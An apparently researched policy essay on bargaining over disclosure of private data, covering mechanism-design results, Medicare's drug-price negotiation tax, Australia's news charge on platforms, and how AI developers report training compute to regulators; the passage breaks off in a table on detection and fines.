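Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, give a more general method. The designer chooses a rule under which no party can gain by misreporting its type, then makes the disagreement point a random outcome with the same distribution as the rule's outcomes. A party that refuses to take part then gets the same mixture of outcomes as if it had ignored its own type and reported one at random. Honest reporting is at least as good as that, so every party will take part. The argument requires the parties' types to be independent.

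In the uniform case, the efficient rule leads to disclosure half the time, so the recipe sets the disagreement point at a 50% chance of disclosure. In the running example, disclosure is always worth more than it costs, so the disagreement point would be certain disclosure at a fixed payment. The law would then impose the deal, and the parties would have nothing to negotiate.

A regulator may find it hard to defend a law that decides such matters by lottery. Segal and Whinston show that the average outcome can replace the lottery if the total gain is convex in the decision. For disclosure, half the records must then produce no more than half the total gain. A default of disclosing half would not meet this condition in the earlier menu example, because half the records were worth 65 out of 100 and cost half as much to disclose.

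Ordinary legal rights often fail to support efficient bargaining. Segal and Whinston prove in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that efficient bargaining is impossible for a wide class of rights and economic settings. One of their conditions is that some type of party can stay out without changing the efficient decision. A firm with a cost of 1 meets this condition if it owns its records outright, because it would keep them whether or not it took part. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) examine in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* when two parties can trade two assets efficiently, which is closer to a settlement covering both a set of records and a permit.

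### Threatening to release information

An agency that cannot fine firms may still be able to make refusing an agreement less attractive by controlling what others learn. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study parties who can each veto a proposed agreement and return to the existing situation, such as a trial or a struggle over industry standards. Before deciding, the parties give private information to a device that will publish some version of it if anyone refuses.

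Suppose a firm that refuses to sign would earn 40 as long as nobody knows what its rival told the regulator. If the regulator published the rival's report, investors and competitors would react, and the firm would earn either 30 or 10 with equal probability. The threat of publication lowers the firm's expected payoff from 40 to 20, much as a failure penalty of 20 would. If publication would instead raise the firm's expected payoff, the regulator should promise not to publish.

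Balzer and Schneider show that, with this tool, a procedure that everyone joins can achieve anything that a procedure some parties refuse to join could achieve. If everyone takes part, the device publishes nothing. The threat of publication loosens the participation constraint but doesn't change the parties' incentives once they have joined, so the procedure must still give them a reason to report honestly.

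The device can reveal only what the other firms have supplied, because a firm that plans to refuse can give it a meaningless report. An agency that obtained those reports by promising confidentiality would therefore have to expose firms that cooperated in order to punish one that didn't. Releasing a summary might avoid this if it hid individual firms' data and still affected the refusing firm.

The threat may also lack credibility. In one of Balzer and Schneider's examples, an established firm knows which of two technologies customers want, and a new competitor doesn't. While the newcomer is unsure, it designs a product somewhere between the two and earns a profit. If it learned which technology customers want, it would build the same product as the established firm, and competition would eliminate its profit. The newcomer can't commit to ignoring this information, so a threat to reveal it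 could persuade the newcomer to accept an agreement.

Once the newcomer has refused, however, the established firm would rather say nothing, because it benefits from the newcomer's ignorance. It can make the threat credible only by setting up the release beforehand and giving up control of it. Balzer and Schneider find that a threat can be credible without this commitment if the holder of the information wants the public to believe the same thing regardless of what the holder knows, and never prefers to prove everything it knows. They also assume that the holder can't fabricate data.

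### Disclosing only to a committed partner

A firm that can prove its cost may not want to, because a regulator that learned the firm's type would set terms that left the firm with no gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from this problem. In the running example, a low-cost firm that proved its cost to a regulator with all the bargaining power would receive 20 and lose its rent.

Evidence can also reveal more than the firm needs to prove. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first proposes a division but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first could attack. So a strong country may keep the inspectors out, receive an offer it considers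 too low and go to war, although both countries would have preferred to settle.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each party submit a commitment device, which fixes in advance what the party will do and disclose, depending on the other party's device. If the devices match, each party reveals its private information and carries out the agreed plan. If they don't, a party reveals nothing to the one that deviated and punishes it. The second country would then admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

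The same arrangement could apply to records. Suppose a firm's files prove that its disclosure cost is 20 but also reveal an old violation for which the regulator could fine it 50. An honest firm would gain only 40 from a deal under the Nash rule, so it would keep the files closed if it expected the fine. Now suppose the regulator commits to paying (100 + proven cost)/2 and ignoring the violation if the firm opens its files, and to refusing any deal if it doesn't. The firm then opens them and gains 40. It would prefer the terms for a cost of 60, but it can't get them because its files prove that its cost is 20.

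This is why Di Giovanni and Clifton can drop the incentive compatibility constraint, which Forges's earlier work on such commitments required. They prove that the parties can reach any feasible set of payoffs, including any efficient one, that gives every type at least as much as it would get if punished. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result therefore no longer applies. But the proof assumes that a party can withhold its information and can't fake it. That assumption may suit logs and test results, but a firm's estimate of what disclosure will cost usually depends on plans and fears that can't be verified from documents.

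A device that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself would reject a partner that intended to behave in the same way but used a different device. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also describe computer programs that simulate one another and cooperate if the others do. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. A cheat could exploit this, but if the chance is 1 per cent, it could gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

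The practical obstacles are serious. A party that shows its program to another may expose the information it wants to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak a secret. They acknowledge that today's human institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that their theory requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that the parties' commitments may be incompatible.

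*From Design to Disclosure* finds that, under its assumptions, a party with evidence can get virtually the same payoffs by disclosing voluntarily as by committing in advance to what it will reveal. However, the game has several equilibria, and in some of them the party is worse off than if it had no evidence.

### Where the threats can fail

A penalty affects the talks only if the firm expects to pay it. Suppose the firm in the running example thinks there is only an even chance that the regulator will enforce the penalty of 30. The expected penalty is then 15, and a high-cost firm will demand at least 45 for its records. The regulator would gain 55 by paying every firm 45, but 57 by offering 5, which only low-cost firms would accept, so it again gives up the high-cost firms' records. A regulator that badly needs the records will be tempted to extend the deadline instead of enforcing the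 penalty, so an automatic penalty is more credible than a discretionary one.

Limited liability has the same effect. If the firm has assets of only 15, a penalty of 30 takes no more from it than a penalty of 15. Designs that rely on payments between the parties may require even larger reserves. Under the uniform rule with entry fees, a firm with a cost of 1 loses 1/12 on average but can lose as much as 1/4. Cramton and colleagues assume that every partner can afford whatever it has to pay.

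A failure penalty lowers the payment, which also leaves the firm with less to lose if it later misreports. Suppose a high-cost firm with assets of 50 agrees to a payment of 30, then saves 40 by leaving out the most expensive records. It has 60 left, so even a fine that takes all of it deters the omission only if the regulator would catch it at least two thirds of the time. With a payment of 60, the firm would have had 90 to lose, and a detection rate of about 44 per cent would have been enough.

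Renegotiation is a further problem. Suppose the firm refuses the offer of 30 and pays the penalty, and the two sides then renegotiate under the Nash rule with no further penalty. A high-cost firm receives 80 and loses 10 overall instead of 30. A low-cost firm that claims a cost of 60 also receives 80 and gains 30 overall instead of 10, so both would refuse the first offer. The statute could prevent this by charging the firm again for each period without an agreement, though the charges might then exceed what the firm can pay.

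Van Damme and Lang doubted Myerson's solutions because the parties might renegotiate. Renegotiation is less of a threat to the efficient rules that a penalty can make possible. Under an efficient rule, the parties fail to agree only when disclosure would cost more than it is worth, so they have no reason to resume bargaining.

A firm may also avoid the penalty by leaving the regulator's jurisdiction. Suppose access to the market is worth 20 to a high-cost firm. The firm would lose 30 whether it accepted the regulator's offer of 30 or refused it, but only 20 by leaving, so it leaves. The regulator then gets records only from low-cost firms and gains 42 on average, less than the 48 it could have gained with no penalty. If it knew how little the market was worth to the firm, it could offer 40 and keep both types. But the firm also knows this value better than the regulator does and has a reason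 to misstate it.

Even when the penalty works, it can fall on firms that have bargained honestly. The high-cost firm in the example tells the truth about its cost and loses 30 whatever it does. If its cost is high because the records contain trade secrets or other people's private data, the law puts the most pressure on a firm with good reasons to resist. The failure to agree may also be the regulator's fault. When the regulator offers −10, a high-cost firm owes a penalty for rejecting terms under which it would have lost 70.

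Charging both sides would discourage unreasonable demands by the regulator. Equal charges cancel out in the Nash formula, so an honest low-cost firm would still receive 60. But taxpayers would pay a public agency's fine, and its officials might not care much about it. An arbitrator could instead decide which side caused the failure, but would need to know the firm's cost to judge whether its demand was reasonable. A narrower law could penalise only a firm that refuses to attend the talks or to provide facts the regulator can check. That would protect firms that honestly disagree, but a low-cost firm could do both and still hold out for 80.

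## Laws that penalise failed negotiations, 2021–2026

Two governments have passed laws that penalise firms when negotiations fail. Since 2022, US law has imposed a tax on drug makers that refuse to agree on a price with Medicare. In August 2026, Australia passed a law that charges technology platforms that lack deals with news publishers. The US law is closer to the bargains analysed so far, because it also requires firms to disclose private cost data.

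### Penalty defaults

The idea behind such laws comes from contract law. When a contract leaves something out, a court fills the gap with a default rule, usually the term most parties would have chosen. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a *penalty default*, a term that the better-informed party dislikes. To get a better term, that party then has to reveal what it knows.

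One example is the rule that a carrier who delays a shipment owes only the losses it could have foreseen. Suppose a delay would cost most customers 100 and one customer 10,000. To be covered for the full loss, that customer must tell the carrier about it. The carrier can then take more care and charge more. The customer has no reason to claim 20,000, because it would then be paying for cover it doesn't need.

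A firm negotiating over disclosure gets better terms by claiming a higher cost, so a penalty default can make the firm talk but can't ensure that it tells the truth.

Bradley Karkkainen later applied the idea to environmental law in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006). The US Endangered Species Act fits his description. It forbids landowners to harm a protected species, but an owner who wants to build can get a permit by submitting a conservation plan. The government doesn't have to survey the land first. The owner has to find out and report how the project would affect the species, but still has a reason to understate the harm.

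### What drug makers report and how the talks run

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate drug prices for the first time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, selects drugs from among those on which it spends most. The U.S. Code's *Negotiation and renegotiation process* lists the data that CMS must consider from each manufacturer:

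- research and development costs, and how far the firm has recouped them;
- the current cost of producing and distributing each unit;
- federal money that supported the drug's discovery;
- patents, patent applications and regulatory approvals;
- US revenue, sales volumes and other market data.

The firm must also report the average price it charges outside the federal government.

CMS can check some of these facts against other records. The patent office holds the patents, and Medicare has records of what it has paid for the drug. Research costs are harder to check, because the firm decides how to divide the cost of shared laboratories and failed projects among its drugs, and it has a reason to assign as much as it can to the drug under negotiation. CMS also considers evidence that the firm doesn't control, such as how well the drug works compared with the alternatives and what those cost.

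Under CMS's timetable for the third round, held in 2026, firms had until 28 February to sign an agreement to negotiate and until 1 March to submit their data. CMS had to make a written offer with a short justification by 1 June. Each firm then had 30 days to accept or make a counteroffer, justified by the same factors as CMS's offer. After further meetings and written offers, CMS had to make its final offer by 30 September, and the firm had to accept or reject it by 31 October.

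The negotiated price can't exceed the lower of two limits. The first is what Medicare's drug plans already pay after discounts or, for drugs given by doctors, Medicare's existing payment rate. The second is a percentage of the average price outside the federal government. That percentage is 75 for most drugs and 40 for drugs approved at least 16 years earlier. A rate of 65 per cent will apply to some drugs approved 12 to 16 years earlier, if their makers first negotiate prices for 2030 or later. There is no lower limit, except a temporary one for some small biotech firms' drugs, and CMS must aim for the lowest price it can get.

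Like the payment cap in the running example, the ceiling limits what a firm can gain by exaggerating its costs. The statute doesn't specify how much an extra dollar of claimed cost should add to the offer, so the firm also can't be sure that exaggerating will be profitable.

### The tax on refusing

A firm that hasn't agreed to a price by the deadline owes an excise tax on its sales of the drug. The U.S. Code's *Designated drugs during noncompliance periods* sets the tax as a share, *a*, of the price plus the tax, so the tax is *a*/(1 − *a*) times the price. At a share of 65 per cent, the tax on a price of $100 is about $186, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *There’s One for You, Nineteen for Me* calculates. If the firm charges $100 without listing the tax separately, the tax authority treats $65 of it as tax, according to KPMG (2023).

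| Days without agreement | Tax as a share of tax plus price | Tax as a share of price | What the firm keeps of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 65% | 186% | $35 |
| 91–180 | 75% | 300% | $25 |
| 181–270 | 85% | 567% | $15 |
| 271 onwards | 95% | 1,900% | $5 |

The timing makes refusal even more expensive. In the third round, the tax would have started on 2 November 2026, but the negotiated prices don't take effect until January 2028. Suppose a drug costs $10 to make and sells to Medicare patients for $100, and CMS offers $40. A firm that signs earns $90 a unit until the end of 2027 and $30 after that. A firm that refuses, and still collects $100, earns $25 a unit for the first 90 days, $15 for the next 90 and $5 for the 90 after that. From the 271st day, it loses $5 a unit.

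The tax continues until the two sides agree, so a firm can't pay a single penalty and then reopen the talks on better terms. It also applies to a firm that never signs the initial agreement to negotiate, or that fails to agree on a new price when CMS renegotiates an old one.

A firm can stop the tax by withdrawing from Medicare's drug discount programmes and from the rebate programme for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. But it has to withdraw all its drugs. A firm with only one drug would leave if CMS offered less than the drug cost to make. A firm that earns $500 million a year from its other drugs under these programmes would do better to stay, even if it lost $400 million a year on the drug under negotiation.

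### Penalties for missing and false data

The same tax applies while a firm's data are overdue. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, a firm that has signed an agreement also owes a civil penalty of $1 million for each day it fails to submit required information. For a big drug, the tax would be the greater threat. Stieber (2026), in *Medicare announces lower prices for 13 drugs*, reports that Medicare spent nearly $4.9 billion in 12 months on Trulicity, Eli Lilly's diabetes drug. That is about $13 million a day, and a 65 per cent tax on it would come to almost $9 million.

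A firm that knowingly provides false information can face a penalty of $100 million for each false item, but only for information supplied under one particular provision. An amendment note in Counsel Stack's *Administrative duties and compliance monitoring* links that provision to two ways a drug can avoid or delay selection for negotiation. CMS describes these as an exception for small biotech firms and a delay for drugs that will soon face competition from a biosimilar, a near-copy of a biological drug. The penalty therefore doesn't appear to cover the cost and revenue data that firms submit for the negotiation itself.

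Other federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to an agency, but prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a firm deliberately lied by assigning a generous share of its shared research costs to one drug. The negotiation law is stricter about prices. A firm that charges more than the agreed price owes ten times the difference, and CMS can detect the overcharge from what pharmacies and hospitals paid.

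### Three rounds of prices

Firms agreed to prices for all 10 drugs in the first round and all 15 in the second. In the third, CMS selected 15 new drugs and chose to renegotiate the price of Tradjenta, a diabetes drug from the second round. It announced prices for 13 of these 16 drugs in November 2026.

| Round | Prices take effect | Drugs priced | Estimated annual saving for Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
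| First | January 2026 | 10 | $6 billion |
| Second | January 2027 | 15 | $8.5 billion (36% of net spending) |
| Third | January 2028 | 13, including Tradjenta again | $9.2 billion (45% of net spending) |

The first figure comes from Fritze and Luhby's *Supreme Court rejects big pharma appeals challenging negotiated drug prices in Medicare* (2026) and the second from Fox Business' *Popular drugs added to Medicare price negotiation program*. The estimates use different years. The third figure falls to $5.5 billion, or 33 per cent, when CMS includes spending under a separate discount programme (Singh, *Medicare Expands Drug Price Negotiations to Part B*). The price cuts vary widely. The price of a 30-day supply of Trulicity will fall from $965 to $150, and that of Biktarvy, an HIV drug, from $4,141 to $2,600.

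None of the three missing prices in the third round was due to a refusal. CMS dropped the arthritis drug Xeljanz and the asthma drug Xolair because competing versions had entered the market. It left out Botox because a federal judge had ruled in October that the drug was derived from plasma and therefore exempt.

Firms have found it more profitable to dispute whether a drug is eligible than to refuse a price. CMS has to judge whether a competing version's marketing is "bona fide", since a firm could otherwise escape negotiation by letting a rival sell a token amount. Teva, an Israeli drug maker, challenged how CMS makes that judgement. *Teva scores rare partial win in CMS price negotiation appeal* (Dunleavy, 2026) reports that an appeals court sent the case back for further review. The government asked the full court to reconsider and warned that the ruling could cause pricing "chaos", according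 to Law360's *Teva Ruling Creates Medicare Drug 'Chaos,' Full DC Circ. Told*. Congress also narrowed the programme in 2025 by widening an exemption for drugs that treat rare diseases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Supreme Court lets Medicare drug price negotiations stand* reports that official estimates put the lost savings at nearly $5 billion.

### Whether the data were true

Firms signed and prices fell, but these results do not show that firms reported their costs honestly. Part of each price cut may come from the ceiling, which depends mainly on prices rather than on claimed costs. For a drug approved at least 16 years earlier, the ceiling alone guarantees a price at least 60 per cent below the average price outside the federal government.

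The tax has mixed effects on a firm's incentive to exaggerate its costs. A threat to walk away over high costs has little credibility, since the firm would lose far more by leaving. But CMS must still consider those costs when it makes an offer, so reporting high costs may be one of the few ways left for the firm to get a better price.

Outsiders can't check the figures because the law keeps proprietary data confidential, and CMS removes such data from its published explanations of prices. A good test would resemble the unannounced backchecks in Gujarat, with independent accountants recalculating the costs of a random sample of drugs. This could be done under the U.S. Code, which allows the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to use the confidential data for the purposes of the programme.

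### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 used arbitration instead of a tax. It allowed the government to designate a digital platform, which then had to bargain with news publishers over payment. If they couldn't agree, an arbitration panel would normally choose one side's final offer.

The threat was enough to get Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, to sign agreements with publishers before the government had designated any company. Meta first briefly blocked Australian news on Facebook, which revealed a weakness in the code: a platform could avoid having to pay by removing news from its services. In 2024 Meta declined to renew its agreements.

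The two sides also disagreed about facts that the platforms know best, because they hold the data on what their users read and what the advertising beside it earns. Thubron, in *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice*, reports that Meta said people don't come to Facebook for news, and that publishers replied that platforms built huge businesses partly by distributing their work.

### How final-offer arbitration affects exaggeration

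In ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator may split the difference, which rewards extreme demands. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator has to pick one side's figure, so a side that makes an extreme demand may lose.

Suppose the regulator in the running example offers 50 for the records of a firm whose cost is 20. The arbitrator picks whichever side's figure is closer to the amount he considers fair. The two sides know only that that amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70.

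| Firm's demand | Chance that the arbitrator picks it | Average payment under final-offer arbitration | Payment if he splits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 57.5 | 55 |
| 70 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 25% | 57.5 | 65 |
| 90 | 0% | 50 | 70 |

The firm does best by demanding 70, and by the same reasoning the regulator does best by offering 50. If the arbitrator were more predictable, the offers would be closer together. With a range of 55 to 65, the firm would demand 65 and the regulator would offer 55. They might as well then settle for 60 themselves, especially if both dislike risk.

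This makes demands more moderate, but it doesn't make firms more honest in the evidence they give, because what the arbitrator considers fair still depends on what he believes about the firm's cost. If the firm convinces him that its cost is 60, the range shifts to between 70 and 90, and the firm gets 80 on average instead of 60. It gains 20 by lying, just as it would under the Nash rule.

### The charge on platforms without deals

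The Australian government proposed a new scheme, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024. The draft law set a charge of 2.25 per cent. On 3 August 2026 the government raised this to 2.5 per cent and added LinkedIn to a list that already included Google, Meta and TikTok, according to Punto Informatico's *Tassa per Big Tech senza accordo con gli editori in Australia*. Parliament passed the law on 20 August.

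Business Day's *Australia to tax tech giants for unpaid local news content* (2026) reports that the law covers companies with a significant social media or search service in Australia and more than A$250 million in local advertising revenue. A platform can offset the charge if it has deals with at least eight publishers. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized publisher reduces it by A$2. No single deal can count for more than a quarter of the charge.

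ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* reports that earlier draft calculations put Meta's charge at more than A$33 million a year. Meta could cancel a charge of that size by paying A$22 million to large publishers or A$16.5 million to smaller ones. The charge applies whether or not a platform carries news, so platforms can no longer avoid paying by blocking news.

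The scheme avoids the dispute over what news is worth to a platform because the charge depends on advertising revenue, which officials can compare with the company's accounts. But a platform must also report the value of its deals with publishers, and both sides may gain by overstating it. If a platform and a large publisher relabelled A$1 million of ordinary advertising as a payment for news, the platform would save A$1.5 million and could share the gain with the publisher.

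The publishers may also have a reason to let talks fail, because the government gives the money from the charge to the news industry. The government expects deals to bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year, but the charge would raise A$350 million to A$400 million if platforms paid it instead. Publishers as a group would therefore receive more if every platform refused to deal. A single publisher has less reason to hold out, since a platform can sign with eight others. The government will divide the money largely by each publisher's number of editorial staff, so a popular publisher with few journalists may prefer a deal.

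Accounts differ on how the law affects the 2021 code. Hamit (2026), in *Australia passes law pushing digital platforms to pay news publishers*, describes the charge as strengthening the code, while Punto Informatico reports that the old rules no longer apply.

### The objection that this is coercion

Drug makers argue that talks backed by such a tax are not negotiations. Fritze and Luhby report that they told the Supreme Court the programme leads to a "sham negotiation" that denies them due process. Most also argued that signing forces them to endorse the government's claim that the agreement is voluntary, which they consider compelled speech. Drug makers also claim that the government takes their property without fair compensation.

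The government replies that no company has to sell to Medicare or Medicaid, and the courts have largely accepted this. In Novo Nordisk's case, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a "30-day exit" in the law lets a firm leave without paying the tax, according to Legal Reader's *Court Upholds Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*. The Fifth Circuit rejected claims based on due process and excessive fines, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Upholds Drug Negotiations In Blow To Big Pharma*. On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear appeals from six manufacturers, which left the lower courts' rulings in place but did not endorse them. The D.C. Circuit also upheld the programme in August. Other courts rejected suits by Merck and AstraZeneca that month, according to Dunleavy's *Merck, AZ lawsuits against Medicare price negotiations swatted down*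 (2026).

The courts have settled whether a firm has a legal right to refuse, but not whether it can realistically do so. The federal government spent more than $250 billion on drugs covered by Medicare in 2021, and a firm can escape the tax only by giving up its share of both that market and Medicaid's. The law therefore meets the participation constraint mainly by making refusal worse. As a result, a firm may accept a price that would not cover its research costs, and CMS can't tell whether it has done so unless the firm's cost data are accurate.

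Meta has similarly called Australia's charge "grossly unfair" and a "discriminatory tax". It described the draft as a government-mandated transfer of wealth from one industry to another. Google pointed to the deals it already had and asked why the plan left out AI companies. The government replies that the charge is meant to get platforms to negotiate again, and it has made signing deals cheaper than paying the charge. But platforms in Australia have no equivalent of the US exit. To avoid both the deals and the charge, a platform would have to close its service in Australia or shrink its advertising business there to below A$250 million a year.

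## Reporting compute use, 2023–2026

Rules for AI developers often depend on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. Regulators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Unlike advertising revenue, training compute doesn't appear in a company's accounts. The developer can work it out from its own records, but outsiders have to estimate it.

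### Why regulators use compute

Regulators would rather know what a model can do, but they can't test that until the model exists. Developers know how much compute they will use earlier, because they have to reserve chips before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines model size and the amount of training data into a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

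The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities. Guha and colleagues also warn that the criteria for registering AI models may not track risk. They point out that small non-language models can predict new toxic chemicals as well as large language models can. An accurate compute report therefore helps a regulator decide which developers to examine, but doesn't show how dangerous their models are.

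### Calculating training compute

The European Commission describes two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, *H* is each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second and *U* is utilisation, the share of that maximum the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and utilisation is 40 per cent. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

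The second method starts from the model. For many large language models,

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

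### What a developer can shade

Utilisation is the easiest figure to misstate, because it varies during a run and only the developer's own logs record it. If the developer in the example claimed 30 per cent instead of 40, its reported total would drop to about 9.2 × 10²⁴ and appear to fall below the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a developer reports just under 10²⁵, the true figure could therefore be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. A developer that deliberately chose the low end would break the rule, but an investigator would find it hard to prove that the estimate wasn't its best judgement.

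Other choices concern what to count:

- **Separate runs.** The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model, so fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) adds to the total. If another firm modifies the model, that firm normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A developer could try to pass off its own later training as another firm's work.
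- **Synthetic data.** If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so publishing the data could lower its total.
- **Teacher models.** A developer can train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one. The smaller model's total need not include the compute used to train its teacher.
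- **Experiments.** Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. A developer might label part of its training as research.
- **Internal use.** The Act can cover a model that the developer never sells, if the developer uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others. Whether a model used only to train other models meets this test is open to argument.

Some of these choices lawfully reduce the total, so a penalty for false reports can't prevent them. For the rest, the regulator needs to see both how much chip time the developer used and how the developer classified it.

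### The US order and the proposed rule

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024. That September, the bureau published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for regular reporting.

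The proposal would have required a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. It would have required the same of anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. At the chip speed in the example, a cluster at the speed threshold has about 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

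After a notice, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would then have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total.

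The proposal counted fine-tuning as training but didn't specify whether to add up the operations from separate stages. A company might have treated two stages of 7 × 10²⁵ operations as two runs, each below the threshold. The proposal also set no specific penalty for a false notice.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, but it focuses on safety documents and incidents rather than regular compute reports.

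Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had proposed broader reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would describe the compute and data for current and upcoming training runs only to governments, but share information about risks more widely. Restricting who sees the commercially sensitive part makes disclosure less harmful to a developer's business without making the report less useful to the regulator.

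### The EU notification

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or learning that they will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run, so the two weeks may start before training does. The notice must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

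A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was incorrect, it can reverse its decision. A reversal removes some of the benefit of a false report, though only after someone discovers the error.

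The Commission couldn't enforce these duties with fines for the first year. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The Commission can fine developers both for failing to notify and for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its questions.

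The Commission also offers developers something like a menu of options. If a developer signs an approved code of practice, the Commission mainly checks whether the developer follows the code and may reduce any fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to show how it complies by other means and may face more requests for information. But signing is weak evidence of honesty, because a developer that plans to distort its reports may also want fewer questions.

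The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review among the Commission's plans, based on an account of an internal note. The guidelines may also have changed. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the original. That date could be a misprint or refer to a revision.

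### Evidence from outside the developer

A regulator can try to check each part of the hardware formula against other records.

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company's records are the most useful. The bills show the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which gives the regulator *N*, *L* and *H*. They don't show utilisation, or whether the chips were training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve, so their records aren't fully independent.

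Chip inventories mainly provide an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have used for training. In 90 days, 100,000 of the chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer with that many chips might have used a tenth of them for training, or nearly all. If it also rents chips elsewhere, it could have exceeded the limit implied by its inventory.

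Power use can show when a data centre was busy. If each of the 4,000 chips in the example accounts for a kilowatt, including cooling, the 90-day run uses about 8,600 megawatt-hours. But chips also draw power while they wait for data or serve customers, so a regulator can't tell from a power bill whether a training job ran efficiently. Power records are more useful for detecting unreported runs than for measuring reported ones.

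Outside researchers can estimate compute from what developers publish, and governments already rely on such estimates. The bureau cited the research group Epoch AI's tracking of large models when it judged that virtually every model then in use fell below its threshold. The European Commission estimated one model's compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP from the 370,000 chip-hours in its published documentation, assuming 50 per cent utilisation. At 35 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Such estimates are least reliable for developers that publish neither their chip-hours nor the size of their models.

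Combining sources helps only if they don't share errors. Averaging two independent estimates, each with a 20 per cent error, would reduce the error to about 14 per cent. But an estimate from cloud records and one from power use may both depend on the same guess about utilisation, in which case the average is hardly more accurate than either.

### A regulator with a 20 per cent error

Suppose the regulator's estimate has a standard error of 20 per cent of the true figure, and the errors are normally distributed. The regulator investigates whenever its estimate exceeds the developer's report by more than 40 per cent.

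An honest developer that used 100 units faces an investigation only if the estimate is above 140, which is two standard errors too high. This happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. A developer that used 100 units but reports 50 faces an investigation if the estimate is above 70. This happens about 93 per cent of the time, because the developer avoids an investigation only if the estimate is at least 1.5 standard errors too low.

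The table assumes that hiding half the compute saves a developer 10, and that hiding less saves proportionately less. The first fine is the minimum needed to deter lying if an investigation always establishes the truth and only liars pay. The second is the minimum needed if the regulator skips the investigation and fines every developer whose report would have triggered one.

| Share of compute reported | Chance of an investigation | Saving from the lie | Fine needed, liars only | Fine needed, automatic |
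|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3% | 0 | – | – |
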